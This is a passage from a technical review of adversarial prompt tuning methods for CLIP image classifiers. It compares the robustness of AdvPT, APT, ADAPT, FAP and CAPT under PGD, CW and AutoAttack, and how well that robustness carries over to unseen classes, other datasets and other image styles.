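| Dataset | ViT-B/16: clean | ViT-B/16: PGD | ViT-B/16: RAP | ViT-L/14: clean | ViT-L/14: PGD | ViT-L/14: RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
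| Flowers | 71.4 → 87.6 | 6.4 → 37.4 | 60.7 → 79.0 | 79.3 → 97.6 | 20.1 → 56.0 | 70.6 → 94.1 |
| Pets | 89.1 → 91.3 | 24.4 → 41.9 | 79.9 → 81.8 | 93.6 → 92.9 | 50.3 → 68.7 | 88.2 → 90.4 |
| Food101 | 86.1 → 84.4 | 14.0 → 38.8 | 68.3 → 68.7 | 91.0 → 90.9 | 34.3 → 54.0 | 81.9 → 82.7 |
| SUN397 | 62.6 → 70.7 | 14.7 → 35.7 | 55.4 → 60.0 | 67.6 → 76.4 | 27.9 → 44.0 | 62.5 → 70.3 |
| DTD | 44.4 → 67.9 | 11.1 → 39.7 | 33.5 → 50.5 | 53.1 → 72.8 | 20.7 → 42.0 | 42.5 → 62.4 |
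| EuroSAT | 47.8 → 68.1 | 22.2 → 55.4 | 19.2 → 40.6 | 58.1 → 79.2 | 23.3 → 62.2 | 42.3 → 50.8 |
| UCF101 | 66.7 → 77.0 | 9.1 → 27.2 | 56.4 → 66.0 | 74.2 → 86.5 | 33.9 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 78.7 |
| ImageNet | 66.1 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 19.9 | 28.6 → 30.2 | 72.8 → 77.8 | 28.5 → 42.9 | 40.2 → 47.6 |
| Average | 66.8 → 77.0 | 13.6 → 37.0 | 50.3 → 59.6 | 73.7 → 84.3 | 29.9 → 52.2 | 61.9 → 72.1 |

Against RAP, AdvPT gains 9 to 10 points on average, about as much as it gains on unaltered images. A prompt could produce this result by fitting the datasets better, without being any harder to attack. Against PGD, the average gain is 22 to 23 points, more than twice the gain on unaltered images, so in this case the prompt has learned something about the attack.

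However, this PGD attack is weak for its budget. The undefended ViT-L/14 still classifies 28.5% of the attacked ImageNet images correctly at 16/255. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the same type of encoder to 0.0% at 2/255, with attacks that used the class texts.

AutoAttack also uses the class texts, and it reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. AdvPT recovered 3 to 30 points, depending on the dataset and encoder, and about 16 on average. But an attacker who does not know about the tuned prompt would presumably aim AutoAttack at the hand-written one. These figures therefore measure defense against adversarial images transferred from one prompt to another, which is easier than defending against an attack on the tuned prompt.

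### AdvPT combined with input cleaning

Zhang and colleagues also combined AdvPT with three methods that process the image before it enters the encoder. Super-resolution reconstructs the image at a higher resolution, DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, and Rescale resizes the image at random. The prompt needed no retraining for the cleaned images. These are the average accuracies under the same PGD attack on ViT-B/16:

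| Cleaning method | Hand-written prompts | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 37.0% |
| Super-resolution | 35.6% | 62.1% |
| DiffPure | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Rescale | 58.8% | 74.5% |

Random resizing alone beats AdvPT alone by 22 points. Together they come within 3 points of AdvPT's accuracy on unaltered images. That is surprisingly high accuracy under an attack at 16/255, probably because the perturbations worked only at the image's original size.

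Zhang and colleagues don't describe an attack that takes the cleaning step into account. An adaptive attacker could average the gradient over many random sizes or backpropagate through the cleaning method. The table shows that AdvPT and input cleaning work together against an attacker who expects neither, but it has no results for one who anticipates both defenses.

### What failed on a standard encoder

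Li and colleagues report that APT fails on standard CLIP but give no accuracies. The only figures in that part of their appendix come from the original study of the pixel border by Aochuan Chen, Lorenz and colleagues. That study used a ResNet18, a small image classifier unrelated to CLIP, on CIFAR-10. The border raised robust accuracy from 0% to 16.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.7%. Li and colleagues call this trade-off unacceptable.

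They suggest that these methods fail because they have too few trainable parameters compared with the encoders, but this can't be the whole explanation. For ImageNet, a linear layer on CLIP's ViT-B/32 has 512,000 weights. Luo and colleagues reached 39.7% robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 on a standard ViT-B/16 by training visual tokens with about 147,000 parameters.

The placement of the trainable parameters seems to matter more, since visual tokens can reduce how far the attack moves the embedding, which is impossible with a text prompt or a linear layer. A pixel border can in principle do the same, but the ResNet18 result suggests that this has serious drawbacks.

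### Testing text prompts against an informed attacker

Zhao and colleagues retrained AdvPT as a baseline for MoAPT and gave the attacker full access to the learned prompt. The encoder was a TeCoA ViT-B/32, the budget was 4/255, and training used all the data. The last column gives the share of correct answers that survived the attack:

| Text prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Surviving share |
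|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.1% | 10.4% | 31% |
| AdvPT | 58.8% | 15.3% | 26% |
| APT | 54.9% | 23.7% | 43% |

APT's true robust accuracy is probably about a point higher, because of the doubtful EuroSAT result mentioned earlier.

AdvPT has the highest clean accuracy of the three, but a smaller share of its correct answers survives under attack than with hand-written prompts. Its better accuracy on unaltered images is enough to explain its whole 4.9-point gain in robust accuracy. On ImageNet, AdvPT's robust accuracy is 9.1%, slightly below the hand-written prompt's 10.3%. Li and colleagues' experiment with constant attacks had suggested that a prompt trained on stored adversarial images would do badly once the attacker knew it, and this more direct test also suggests that.

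Zhao and colleagues' comparison used a robust encoder, so it doesn't show how AdvPT would do on a standard one. The closest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained a text prompt with fresh attacks on a standard ViT-B/16, one of the two encoders in the AdvPT experiments. With that prompt, the model had 3.9% robust accuracy at ε = 1/255, a sixteenth of the budget at which Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT. Since training on fresh attacks worked better than AdvPT in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, there is little reason to expect AdvPT to do well on a standard encoder. Luo and colleagues write that an attacker can easily bypass AdvPT, but they use one text-prompt baseline to represent both AdvPT and APT, so they give no separate figure for AdvPT.

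Luo and colleagues measured 38.0% robust accuracy for a text prompt on a standard ViT-L/14, which does not fit Li and colleagues' conclusion. The earlier caution about Luo and colleagues' results on this encoder also applies here, and their PGD attack used steps of 1/255, as large as the whole budget, which makes it hard to refine a perturbation. Alternatively, larger encoders may give a text prompt more to work with. Until someone repeats the test with a stronger attack, the result is only weak evidence against Li and colleagues' conclusion.

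Both original findings can therefore be true for the smaller encoders. A text prompt on a standard encoder helps against an attacker who does not know the prompt, but does very little against one who does.

### Encoders and attackers in the main methods

The table also includes ADAPT, the method Chen and colleagues propose. It trains a text prompt alongside "decoy" prompts, which are meant to absorb patterns that help only on the training classes. A second version uses joint prompts.

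| Method | Learned prompt | Frozen image encoder | ε in testing | Attacker knows the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPT | text | standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 16/255 | no |
| APT | text | TeCoA ViT-B/32 and ResNet50 | 1/255 and 4/255 | yes |
| MoAPT | several texts and a router | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | yes, and the router |
| ADAPT | text or joint | TeCoA ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, FARE ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1/255 and 4/255 | yes |
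| CAPT | joint | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 1/255 and 4/255 | presumably |
| FAP | joint | standard ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | yes |
| Prompt distillation (APD) | joint | standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 1/255 | yes |

The entry for CAPT is an inference. Yang and colleagues compare CAPT's accuracies with those Li and colleagues obtained for APT by attacking the learned prompt, and this comparison is fair only if CAPT faced the same kind of attack.

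FAP and APD are the only methods here that protect a standard encoder against an attacker who knows the prompt, and both train visual tokens. Their main results use ε = 1/255, the smallest budget in use, so they don't show whether prompts alone can protect a standard encoder at 4/255. Li and colleagues' conclusion holds for text prompts on the encoders they used, and probably for linear layers and pixel borders, but at 1/255 it does not hold for tokens inside the image encoder.

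### The same prompt on different encoders

Chen and colleagues trained the same kinds of prompt on several encoders, which helps separate the encoder's contribution from the prompt's. They used two sizes of TeCoA encoder as well as FARE, an adversarial fine-tuning method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP*. FARE trains the encoder to keep its embedding of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, and needs no labels or class texts.

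The table compares hand-written prompts with APT at ε = 4/255, averaged over ten datasets without ImageNet. It covers only the classes used for training, with 16 images per class:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 44.6% → 60.0% | 14.9% → 28.8% | 34% → 48% |
| FARE ViT-B/32 | 50.7% → 69.3% | 18.8% → 35.5% | 37% → 51% |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 49.3% → 76.0% | 35.5% → 59.9% | 72% → 79% |

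(The averages for TeCoA ViT-B/32 include a clean accuracy of 59.5% for hand-written prompts on Food101, which is probably a misprint. Without that dataset, the surviving share rises from 37% to 49%.)

With hand-written prompts, switching from the smaller TeCoA encoder to the larger one, ViT-L/14, raises robust accuracy by about 21 points. That is more than the 14 points APT adds on the smaller encoder. APT still helps on the larger encoder, where it adds 24 points.

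On ViT-L/14, most correct answers already survive the attack, and the prompt raises robust accuracy mainly by producing more correct answers. If the share that survives had stayed at 72%, the increase in clean accuracy alone would have raised robust accuracy to about 55%, which accounts for 19 of the 24 points gained. On the smaller TeCoA encoder, the same calculation accounts for only 5 of the 14 points.

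#### Encoders other than OpenAI's CLIP

Tests beyond OpenAI's CLIP are rare. Apart from the border on ResNet18, the relevant test is Chen and colleagues' experiment with a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The model was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. On the training classes, APT reached 69.8% clean accuracy and 35.4% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and ADAPT reached 71.8% and 35.6%.

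These figures would overturn Li and colleagues' conclusion if the encoder were standard. A text prompt would then be about nine times as robust as the one Luo and colleagues tested on ViT-B/16, at four times the budget. Chen and colleagues name the encoder's pre-training data but mention no adversarial fine-tuning, and they give no result with hand-written prompts. But APT's accuracies are almost identical to those on the FARE encoder, so OpenCLIP had probably been adversarially fine-tuned too. If so, the experiment shows that prompt tuning works on CLIP-style models with other training data, but it doesn't test standard encoders.

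### How much comes from the encoder and how much from the prompt?

Results from the earlier sections allow a rough estimate for ViT-B/32 at ε = 1/255. All of them are averages over the same 11 datasets, and the learned prompts use 16 training images per class:

| Encoder | Hand-written prompts | Learned text prompt | Joint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3% | 6.4% | 34.6% (FAP) |
| TeCoA | 32.1% | 49.0% (APT) | 52.7% (CAPT) |

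A text prompt makes a robust encoder more robust but helps little without one. With a text prompt and a TeCoA encoder, robust accuracy is 44.7 points higher than for undefended CLIP. Replacing only the encoder gives 27.8 of these points (62%), and replacing only the prompt gives 2.1 (5%). The remaining third appears only when the defender replaces both, because the attack moves the robust encoder's embeddings less, which lets the learned text make use of them.

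Joint prompts depend less on having a robust encoder. On a standard encoder, FAP adds 30.3 points of robust accuracy and ends up slightly more robust than TeCoA with hand-written prompts. Its clean accuracy is also much higher, at 65.3% compared with 45.2%. The comparison favors FAP because it trains on each dataset separately, while TeCoA trained only on ImageNet. Starting from a TeCoA encoder still seems to help, since CAPT, which does so, is 18.1 points more robust than FAP. Some of this difference may come from CAPT's larger prompts and longer training, and no one has run either method on both encoders in otherwise identical conditions.

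At ε = 4/255, the TeCoA encoder with hand-written prompts already reaches about half of APT's 20.2% robust accuracy. The other half comes from APT's learned text prompt, which does not work without this encoder.

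## Does the robustness carry over to classes the prompt was not trained on?

A text prompt with shared vectors can be used with any class name, just as a hand-written prompt can. But training fits the vectors to particular classes, and the gains in the previous sections were measured on those classes.

Researchers use three tests to check whether the robustness carries over. In a base-to-new test, they train the prompt on some of a dataset's classes (the base classes) and test it on the others (the new classes). In a cross-dataset test, they train it on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and test it on others. In a style test, they train it on ImageNet's photos and test it on the same classes in another form, such as sketches.

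### New classes from the same dataset

Chen and colleagues ran an extensive base-to-new test. They trained on 16 images per base class and attacked both groups of classes with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. Every method started from the same TeCoA ViT-B/32, including FAP, which its own paper had tested on a standard encoder. These are averages over 11 datasets:

| Method | Base: clean | Base: robust | New: clean | New: robust |
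|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| APT | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| ADAPT | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |
| FAP | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| ADAPT, joint version | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% |

Compared with the untuned model, APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the base classes but cuts it by about a third on new classes. FAP and ADAPT roughly match the untuned model on new classes, and only the joint version of ADAPT improves on it, by 1.6 points.

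Chen and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the four columns, and ADAPT beats the untuned model by 5.4 points on this measure. That lead comes entirely from the base classes. On the new classes, ADAPT has slightly lower clean and robust accuracy than hand-written prompts.

The pattern is similar at a smaller budget, under a stronger attack and on other encoders. The table gives robust accuracy on new classes. The first column averages 11 datasets and the others leave out ImageNet:

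| Method | ViT-B/32, PGD, ε = 1/255 | ViT-B/32, AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | TeCoA ViT-L/14, PGD, ε = 4/255 | FARE ViT-B/32, PGD, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 41.6% | 13.2% | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| APT | 31.7% | 8.6% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| ADAPT | 38.0% | 12.6% | 38.0% | 20.3% |
| FAP | 43.3% | 12.2% | 38.8% | 22.4% |
| ADAPT, joint version | 45.9% | 13.8% | 40.8% | 25.7% |

In every column, APT loses 5 to 10 points and the text version of ADAPT scores slightly below the hand-written prompts. Under AutoAttack, the joint version's lead over no tuning shrinks to 0.6 points.

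(The AutoAttack averages are probably about a tenth too low. The PGD averages published beside them match the results for individual datasets only if one divides the sum over ten datasets by eleven. Correcting this would raise all five figures by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.)

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), which proposes a newer method, also calls overfitting to the base classes a common failure of adversarial prompt tuning.

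APT does worse than hand-written prompts on attacked images of new classes mainly because the learned prompt makes CLIP worse at recognizing those classes even without an attack. With hand-written prompts, 38% of the correct answers on new classes stay correct under PGD, and with APT 36% do. If the share had stayed at 38%, the drop in clean accuracy alone would still have lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6 points, compared with the actual 5.2.

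### Shortcuts specific to the base classes

Chen and colleagues tracked the losses of an APT prompt as it trained on Caltech101. The loss on attacked images stayed stable for base classes but rose for new classes. The gap between the losses on attacked and clean images also grew, but only for the new classes. They call this robust generalization overfitting, to distinguish it from the more familiar overfitting, where a model gets worse on unseen images of its own training classes. The gap appeared at every learning rate they tried from 0.001 to 0.004 and every training length from 50 to 200 passes, though its size varied.

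Their explanation is that the prompt learns shortcuts, which are patterns that help classify attacked images of the base classes but have no lasting connection to what the images show. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which each image has two features, the first semantic and the second a shortcut. Among the base classes, birds cluster around (1.5, 3) and non-birds around (−1.5, −3). Among the new classes, the semantic feature keeps its meaning but the shortcut reverses, so birds cluster around (1.5, −3) and non-birds around (−1.5, 3).

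A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and answers "bird" if the weighted sum is positive. If an attacker may change each feature by the same amount, three choices of weights compare as follows:

| Weights (semantic, shortcut) | Change that flips an average base-class bird | Average new-class bird, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | correct |
| (1, 2) | 2.5 | wrong |
| (0, 1) | 3.0 | wrong |

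Adversarial training on the base classes favors the shortcut because the shortcut separates those classes by a wider margin. In Chen and colleagues' example, the learned weights heavily favor the shortcut, and robust accuracy on the new classes is 0%.

The average new-class bird in this example is misclassified even without an attack, so the example shows how a prompt can learn a shortcut from any kind of training. Yang and colleagues point out that CoOp's prompts, which are trained only on clean images, also overfit. Chen and colleagues' base-to-new test includes no prompt trained on clean images, so it remains unclear how much adversarial training adds to the overfitting.

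The example is also extreme because its shortcut reverses. A real shortcut would more often just stop being useful. EuroSAT may be an exception, since APT's clean accuracy on its new classes is 12.0%, below the 20% or so expected from guessing among five new classes if the dataset's ten classes are split evenly.

### ADAPT's decoys and anchor

ADAPT tries to find the shortcuts with decoy prompts and steer the real prompt, called the target, away from them. Let w_c, d_c and h_c be the text embeddings of class c with the target, a decoy and the hand-written prompt. One training step works as follows:

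1. Attack the images with three steps of PGD, using the target prompt.
2. Pick one decoy at random from a small pool, and update it to reduce $\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,d,y)+\alpha\cos(d,h)$.
3. Update the target to reduce $\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,w,y)+\beta\,\|w-h\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar w,\bar d)$, where the bars stand for averages over all classes.

The decoy has to classify the attacked images correctly while staying unlike the hand-written prompt. Chen and colleagues expect this to push the decoy towards shortcuts. In the target's loss, the β term keeps the class texts close to the hand-written ones, and the λ term (the orthogonality loss) is smallest when the averaged target and decoy embeddings are at right angles. The text version uses two decoys and the joint version uses four. The defender discards the decoys after training, so classifying an image takes about as long as with APT. On ImageNet,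 training takes 9.7 hours instead of 5.8 and uses more than twice the memory.

Removing parts of the method has almost no effect on robust accuracy for the base classes, which stays between 27.4% and 27.6%. The new classes show the difference:

| Version | New: clean | New: robust |
|---|---|---|
| APT | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| ADAPT without the anchor | 34.1% | 12.5% |
| ADAPT without the orthogonality loss | 37.5% | 13.2% |
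| ADAPT without the decoy pool | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| ADAPT without the α term | 38.3% | 15.0% |
| ADAPT | 39.0% | 15.7% |

The anchor provides most of ADAPT's gain in clean accuracy over APT. Without the orthogonality loss, the decoys have no influence on the target, but the anchor alone still provides 7.4 of the 8.9 points. It pulls the prompt back towards the text that already worked better on new classes.

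The decoys affect the target prompt only through the orthogonality loss, so removing all the decoys should give the same target prompt as removing that loss. But the table's rows for these two removals differ by 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Perhaps "without the decoy pool" means that one decoy remained. If not, the difference is noise as large as some of the effects in the table.

It is also unclear why the orthogonality loss helps. The loss compares averages over all classes, which represent what the class texts have in common. CLIP's decision boundaries depend on the differences between class texts, and the shared component cancels out of those differences. The loss can therefore move the boundaries only indirectly, by changing the prompt vectors that determine both the averages and the differences.

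Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the target and decoy prompts to pick the three most promising wrong classes, attacks towards each and keeps the best result. Under this attack, ADAPT's robust accuracy falls from 27.5% to 23.6% on the base classes and from 15.7% to 13.7% on the new ones. They did not run a similar attack with three target classes on APT or FAP, so the drop may have little to do with the decoys.

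### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues support ADAPT with a theorem about new classes. It assumes that the embedding space splits into two perpendicular subspaces, S for semantic features and U for shortcuts, so that every image embedding is a sum f(x) = s(x) + u(x), where u(x) has length at most B. The hand-written text embeddings lie entirely in S. For at least a share 1 − ζ of the new-class images, the semantic part gives the right class a lead of at least γ:

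$$s(x)\cdot(h_y-h_c)\ge\gamma\qquad\text{for every }c\neq y.$$

Let ε_sem be the largest distance between a learned text embedding and the hand-written one for the same class, and ε_U the length of the largest component that any learned text embedding has in U. If

$$\gamma>2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}}+2B\,\varepsilon_U,$$

then the learned prompt has an error rate of at most ζ on new classes, whatever happens to the shortcut part. The proof splits the right class's lead in two. Replacing the hand-written texts with the learned ones lowers the semantic part of the lead by at most 2ε_sem, and the shortcut part can subtract at most 2Bε_U. Under the condition, something is always left over.

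The theorem is correct but weak. Hand-written prompts automatically meet its condition because ε_sem and ε_U are both zero for them, so the theorem can show that a learned prompt keeps their guarantee, but not that it improves on them. It also doesn't separately justify the orthogonality loss. The hand-written embeddings have no component in U, so ε_U can never exceed ε_sem, and a strong enough anchor satisfies the condition by itself.

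The bound is also very loose for attacked images. If an image has a lead of γ in S, the hand-written prompt classifies it correctly, but that prompt classifies only 16% of new-class images correctly under PGD at ε = 4/255. To cover every permitted perturbation, ζ would therefore have to be at least 84%.

Does CLIP's embedding space split in this way? Chen and colleagues describe the split as an abstraction and not as an exact claim about CLIP, but they tested it on the textures in DTD. They trained a matrix on the base classes to extract the part of each image embedding that is useful there, and treated this part as U and the remainder as S. They then classified each part with hand-written prompts. The first row comes from their main experiment:

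| Part of the image embedding | Base: clean | Base: robust | New: clean | New: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 32.9% | 16.1% | 34.3% | 18.5% |
| Extracted part (U) | 37.3% | 15.7% | 22.5% | 10.7% |
| Remainder (S) | 19.9% | 9.8% | 30.6% | 15.0% |

They take the result as support, since the extracted part does better on base classes and the remainder does better on new ones. But the result conflicts with the theorem's assumptions. If the hand-written texts lay entirely in S, they would be perpendicular to everything in U, and every class would get the same score from the extracted part. Instead, the extracted part gives 37.3% accuracy on base classes. Removing it also lowers accuracy on new classes from 34.3% to 30.6%, so it contains information about them too. The features that help with base classes and those that help with new ones seem to overlap considerably.

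### Other datasets, after training on ImageNet

Li and colleagues had earlier found a more encouraging result for APT. They trained a single shared vector on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on their ten other datasets. Average robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 12.1%, up from 10.4% for TeCoA. Accuracy rose on every dataset, but over 40% of the total gain came from pets, where it rose from 14.6% to 21.9%. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so many of the pet classes were not really new.

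The table adds later results from the same kind of test:

| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ten other datasets | Robust accuracy, ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (Li and colleagues) | 31.4% | 10.4% |
| APT, 100 images per class, 1 vector | 32.5% | 12.1% |
| None (Chen and colleagues) | 33.0% | 10.9% |
| APT, 16 images per class, 16 vectors | 31.5% | 11.7% |
| FAP, 16 images per class | 31.5% | 11.9% |
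| ADAPT, 16 images per class | 32.4% | 11.7% |
| ADAPT, joint version, 16 images per class | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| CAPT, 100 images per class | 48.7% | 19.7% |

In Chen and colleagues' version, APT gains only 0.9 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy. ADAPT's decoys and anchor add almost nothing to its robustness here. Even Li and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points is small compared with the 9.9 points APT adds when it trains on 16 images per class from the test dataset.

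Yang and colleagues report that CAPT improves robust accuracy on nine of the ten datasets, and by 9.3 points on average over all ten. The exception is EuroSAT, where robust accuracy falls from 11.0% to 2.0%, which they attribute to the difference between satellite images and ImageNet's photos. When CAPT is trained without the target of matching the original CLIP's predictions, its average robust accuracy is 17.5%, about 2 points lower.

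CAPT's gains are hard to reconcile with the other results. After training only on ImageNet, CAPT has 61.2% clean accuracy on Food101, compared with 20.3% for the untuned encoder. FAP, which also trains deep joint prompts on a TeCoA encoder, has 22.8%. CAPT used more images and longer prompts, but a gap this large could also arise if its encoder had lost less accuracy in adversarial fine-tuning than the baselines' encoder. Rerunning both methods on the same encoder would show whether the encoder explains the gap.

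### Does the breadth of the training classes explain the difference?

On most datasets, APT lowers robustness on classes the prompt was not trained on. But when the prompt is trained on ImageNet, APT slightly raises robustness on other datasets. This may be because shortcuts that work for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes are rarer, and more likely to work elsewhere, than shortcuts that work for a few dozen kinds of flower.

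Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained prompts on all the data in Caltech101, which has only about a hundred classes, and tested them on nine other datasets. APT had 14.8% clean and 3.4% robust accuracy, and MoAPT had 18.4% and 4.9%. MoAPT generalized better than APT, as they claim, but both did worse than hand-written prompts, which average 27.4% and 6.7% on the same nine datasets, according to the per-dataset results elsewhere in their paper. Compared with hand-written prompts, training on Caltech101 therefore reduced robust accuracy on other datasets by about half for APT and about a quarter for MoAPT.

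The individual results of Chen and colleagues' base-to-new test also allow a rough check. The class counts are for the whole datasets, of which the prompt saw only the base classes:

| Dataset | Classes | New, robust: hand-written | New, robust: APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 22.4% | 5.3% |
| Pets | 37 | 29.3% | 23.2% |
| DTD | 47 | 18.5% | 10.8% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Caltech101 | about 100 | 54.4% | 42.0% |
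| Food101 | 101 | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| SUN397 | 397 | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 13.7% | 12.5% |

EuroSAT, which has the fewest classes, loses about three quarters of its robust accuracy, while ImageNet, which has the most, loses about a tenth, the smallest relative loss among the nine datasets that get worse. For the datasets in between, the number of classes predicts little about the loss. SUN397, for example, has more than ten times as many classes as Pets but loses a larger share of its robust accuracy.

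Breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because a prompt trained on some of ImageNet's classes still loses robustness on the rest. This may be because TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to the hand-written prompt on ImageNet. Changing the prompt would then be more likely to reduce robustness on the ImageNet classes it was not trained on than on another dataset, where the hand-written prompt fits less well. Because of this earlier fit, training on ImageNet may also not change the prompt much, which would limit the loss of robustness on other datasets.

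Training length may also matter. Chen and colleagues trained APT for 200 passes on most datasets and 50 on ImageNet. They trained FAP, which did much better on new classes, for only 10. None of these papers varies the number of training classes while holding the dataset and the amount of training fixed, so the effect of using more classes is uncertain, though probably substantial.

### The same classes in a different style

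A change of style leaves the class names as they were, so a prompt has less opportunity to fail. Li and colleagues trained on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested on four variants of the dataset: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions). They measured robust accuracy at ε = 4/255:

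| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 10.3% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| APT, shared vectors | 12.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| APT, separate vectors | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Trained linear layer | 12.9% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The shared prompt outperforms hand-written prompts on all four ImageNet variants, though its lead shrinks from 2.1 points on ImageNet to between 0.3 and 1.6. The linear layer is the most robust on ImageNet and V2 but does worse than hand-written prompts on the other three variants. The shared prompt's decision boundaries still come from class names and the text encoder, which may be why they work better on drawings.

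Chen and colleagues found a similarly modest gain for APT on V2, Sketch, R and ImageNet-A, a set of photos that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Average robust accuracy rose from 6.9% to 7.7%, and ADAPT reached 7.8%. FAP and the joint version of ADAPT reached 7.6% but had lower clean accuracy than the untuned model. Yang and colleagues again report much larger gains for CAPT, with robust accuracy of 17.0% on V2, 15.7% on Sketch and 13.4% on R, but the doubt about its encoder applies to these figures too.

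## How much robustness do trained prompts keep under stronger attacks?

Most of the robust accuracies in the previous sections were measured with PGD, and a stronger attack would break more images. The important figure for a defender is how much of the gain over hand-written prompts remains under such an attack. APT keeps most, but not all, of its gain. AdvPT's gain seems to depend on the attacker not knowing the prompt. CAPT has some of the highest robust accuracies, but nobody has published results for it under a stronger attack.

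### Why a fixed prompt is easy to attack

A text prompt is fixed after training, so an attacker who knows it can compute the class embeddings $w_k$ once and no longer needs the text encoder. As with a hand-written prompt, the classifier is then the image encoder $f$ followed by a fixed linear layer, with scores $g_k(x)=f(x)\cdot w_k/\tau$. The attacker can run any standard attack on $g$.

Nothing in g is random and every part of it is differentiable, so the attacker gets exact gradients. Visual tokens do not change this, because a fixed set of tokens only replaces f with another fixed function. MoAPT's router makes the text embeddings depend on the image, but the attacker can backpropagate through the router too. The adaptive attack on a trained prompt is therefore just a standard attack that uses the right prompt. (Defenses that adjust the prompt to each image are harder to attack in this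 way.)

Li and colleagues argue on these grounds that their evaluation of APT is already adaptive. Their attack does adapt to the prompt, but PGD can still miss adversarial images that it would find with a different loss or step size.

The APT paper also discusses an attacker who tunes extra prompt vectors to trigger wrong answers, but it excludes this case because its threat model lets the attacker change only the image. That seems reasonable, since someone who can edit the defender's prompt hardly needs adversarial images. The paper says APT should still help in this case but reports no experiment.

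### APT under CW and AutoAttack

Li and colleagues tested APT with three further attacks. The prompts have 16 vectors and come from training on all the data, and the attacker knows them. These are averages over 11 datasets at ε = 4/255:

| Text prompt | Clean | TPGD | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 32.98% | 23.34% | 10.34% | 10.02% | 8.55% |
| APT, shared vectors | 54.95% | 39.40% | 24.76% | 22.17% | 19.69% |
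| APT, separate vectors | 59.43% | 42.80% | 27.05% | 24.69% | 22.47% |

With shared vectors, APT's gain over hand-written prompts is 14.4 percentage points under PGD, 12.2 under CW and 11.1 under AutoAttack, so 77% of the gain remains under the strongest attack. With separate vectors, the gain falls from 16.7 points under PGD to 13.9 under AutoAttack, so 83% remains. AutoAttack used only 5,000 ImageNet test images because the full set would have taken too long, but ImageNet is one of 11 datasets, so this can hardly have changed the average.

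TPGD is much weaker than the other attacks. It maximizes the KL divergence between CLIP's predictions for the clean and altered images without using the label, so some of its changes to the image can make CLIP more confident in the right class. Adding such an attack hardly makes an evaluation more demanding.

When the attack changes from PGD to CW, hand-written prompts lose 3% of their robust accuracy, while APT's shared vectors lose 10% and its separate vectors lose 9%. This suggests that APT's prompts are partly specialized against cross-entropy, the loss that its training attacks maximize. Alternatively, the tuned model may be more confident, which would make the gradient of cross-entropy smaller and PGD less effective.

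Part of APT's gain comes from classifying more clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack, 26% of correct answers survive with hand-written prompts and 36% with shared vectors. If APT's share were also 26%, its higher clean accuracy would still raise robust accuracy to about 14.2%. So about 5.7 points of the 11.1-point gain come from additional correct answers, and 5.4 come from answers being harder to overturn. Under PGD, the same calculation gives 6.9 and 7.5 points. The stronger attack mainly reduces the gain from answers being harder to overturn, which is the gain adversarial training is meant to provide.

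The experiment does not test a prompt trained on clean images. Under PGD, with 16 images per class, such a prompt gains about 3 points, compared with 9.9 for APT. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is unknown, so it is unclear how much adversarial training contributes to the 11.1 points that remain.

### When the attacker has the wrong prompt

Li and colleagues also attacked these prompts with images computed from each of the six texts in their earlier experiment. The defender's prompt stays the same in each row's model, and only the attacker's text changes:

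| Attacker's text | APT, shared vectors | APT, separate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The learned prompt | 24.76% | 27.05% |
| Class name only | 35.78% | 42.43% |
| a photo of a [class] | 35.30% | 42.09% |
| an image of a [class] | 35.37% | 42.10% |
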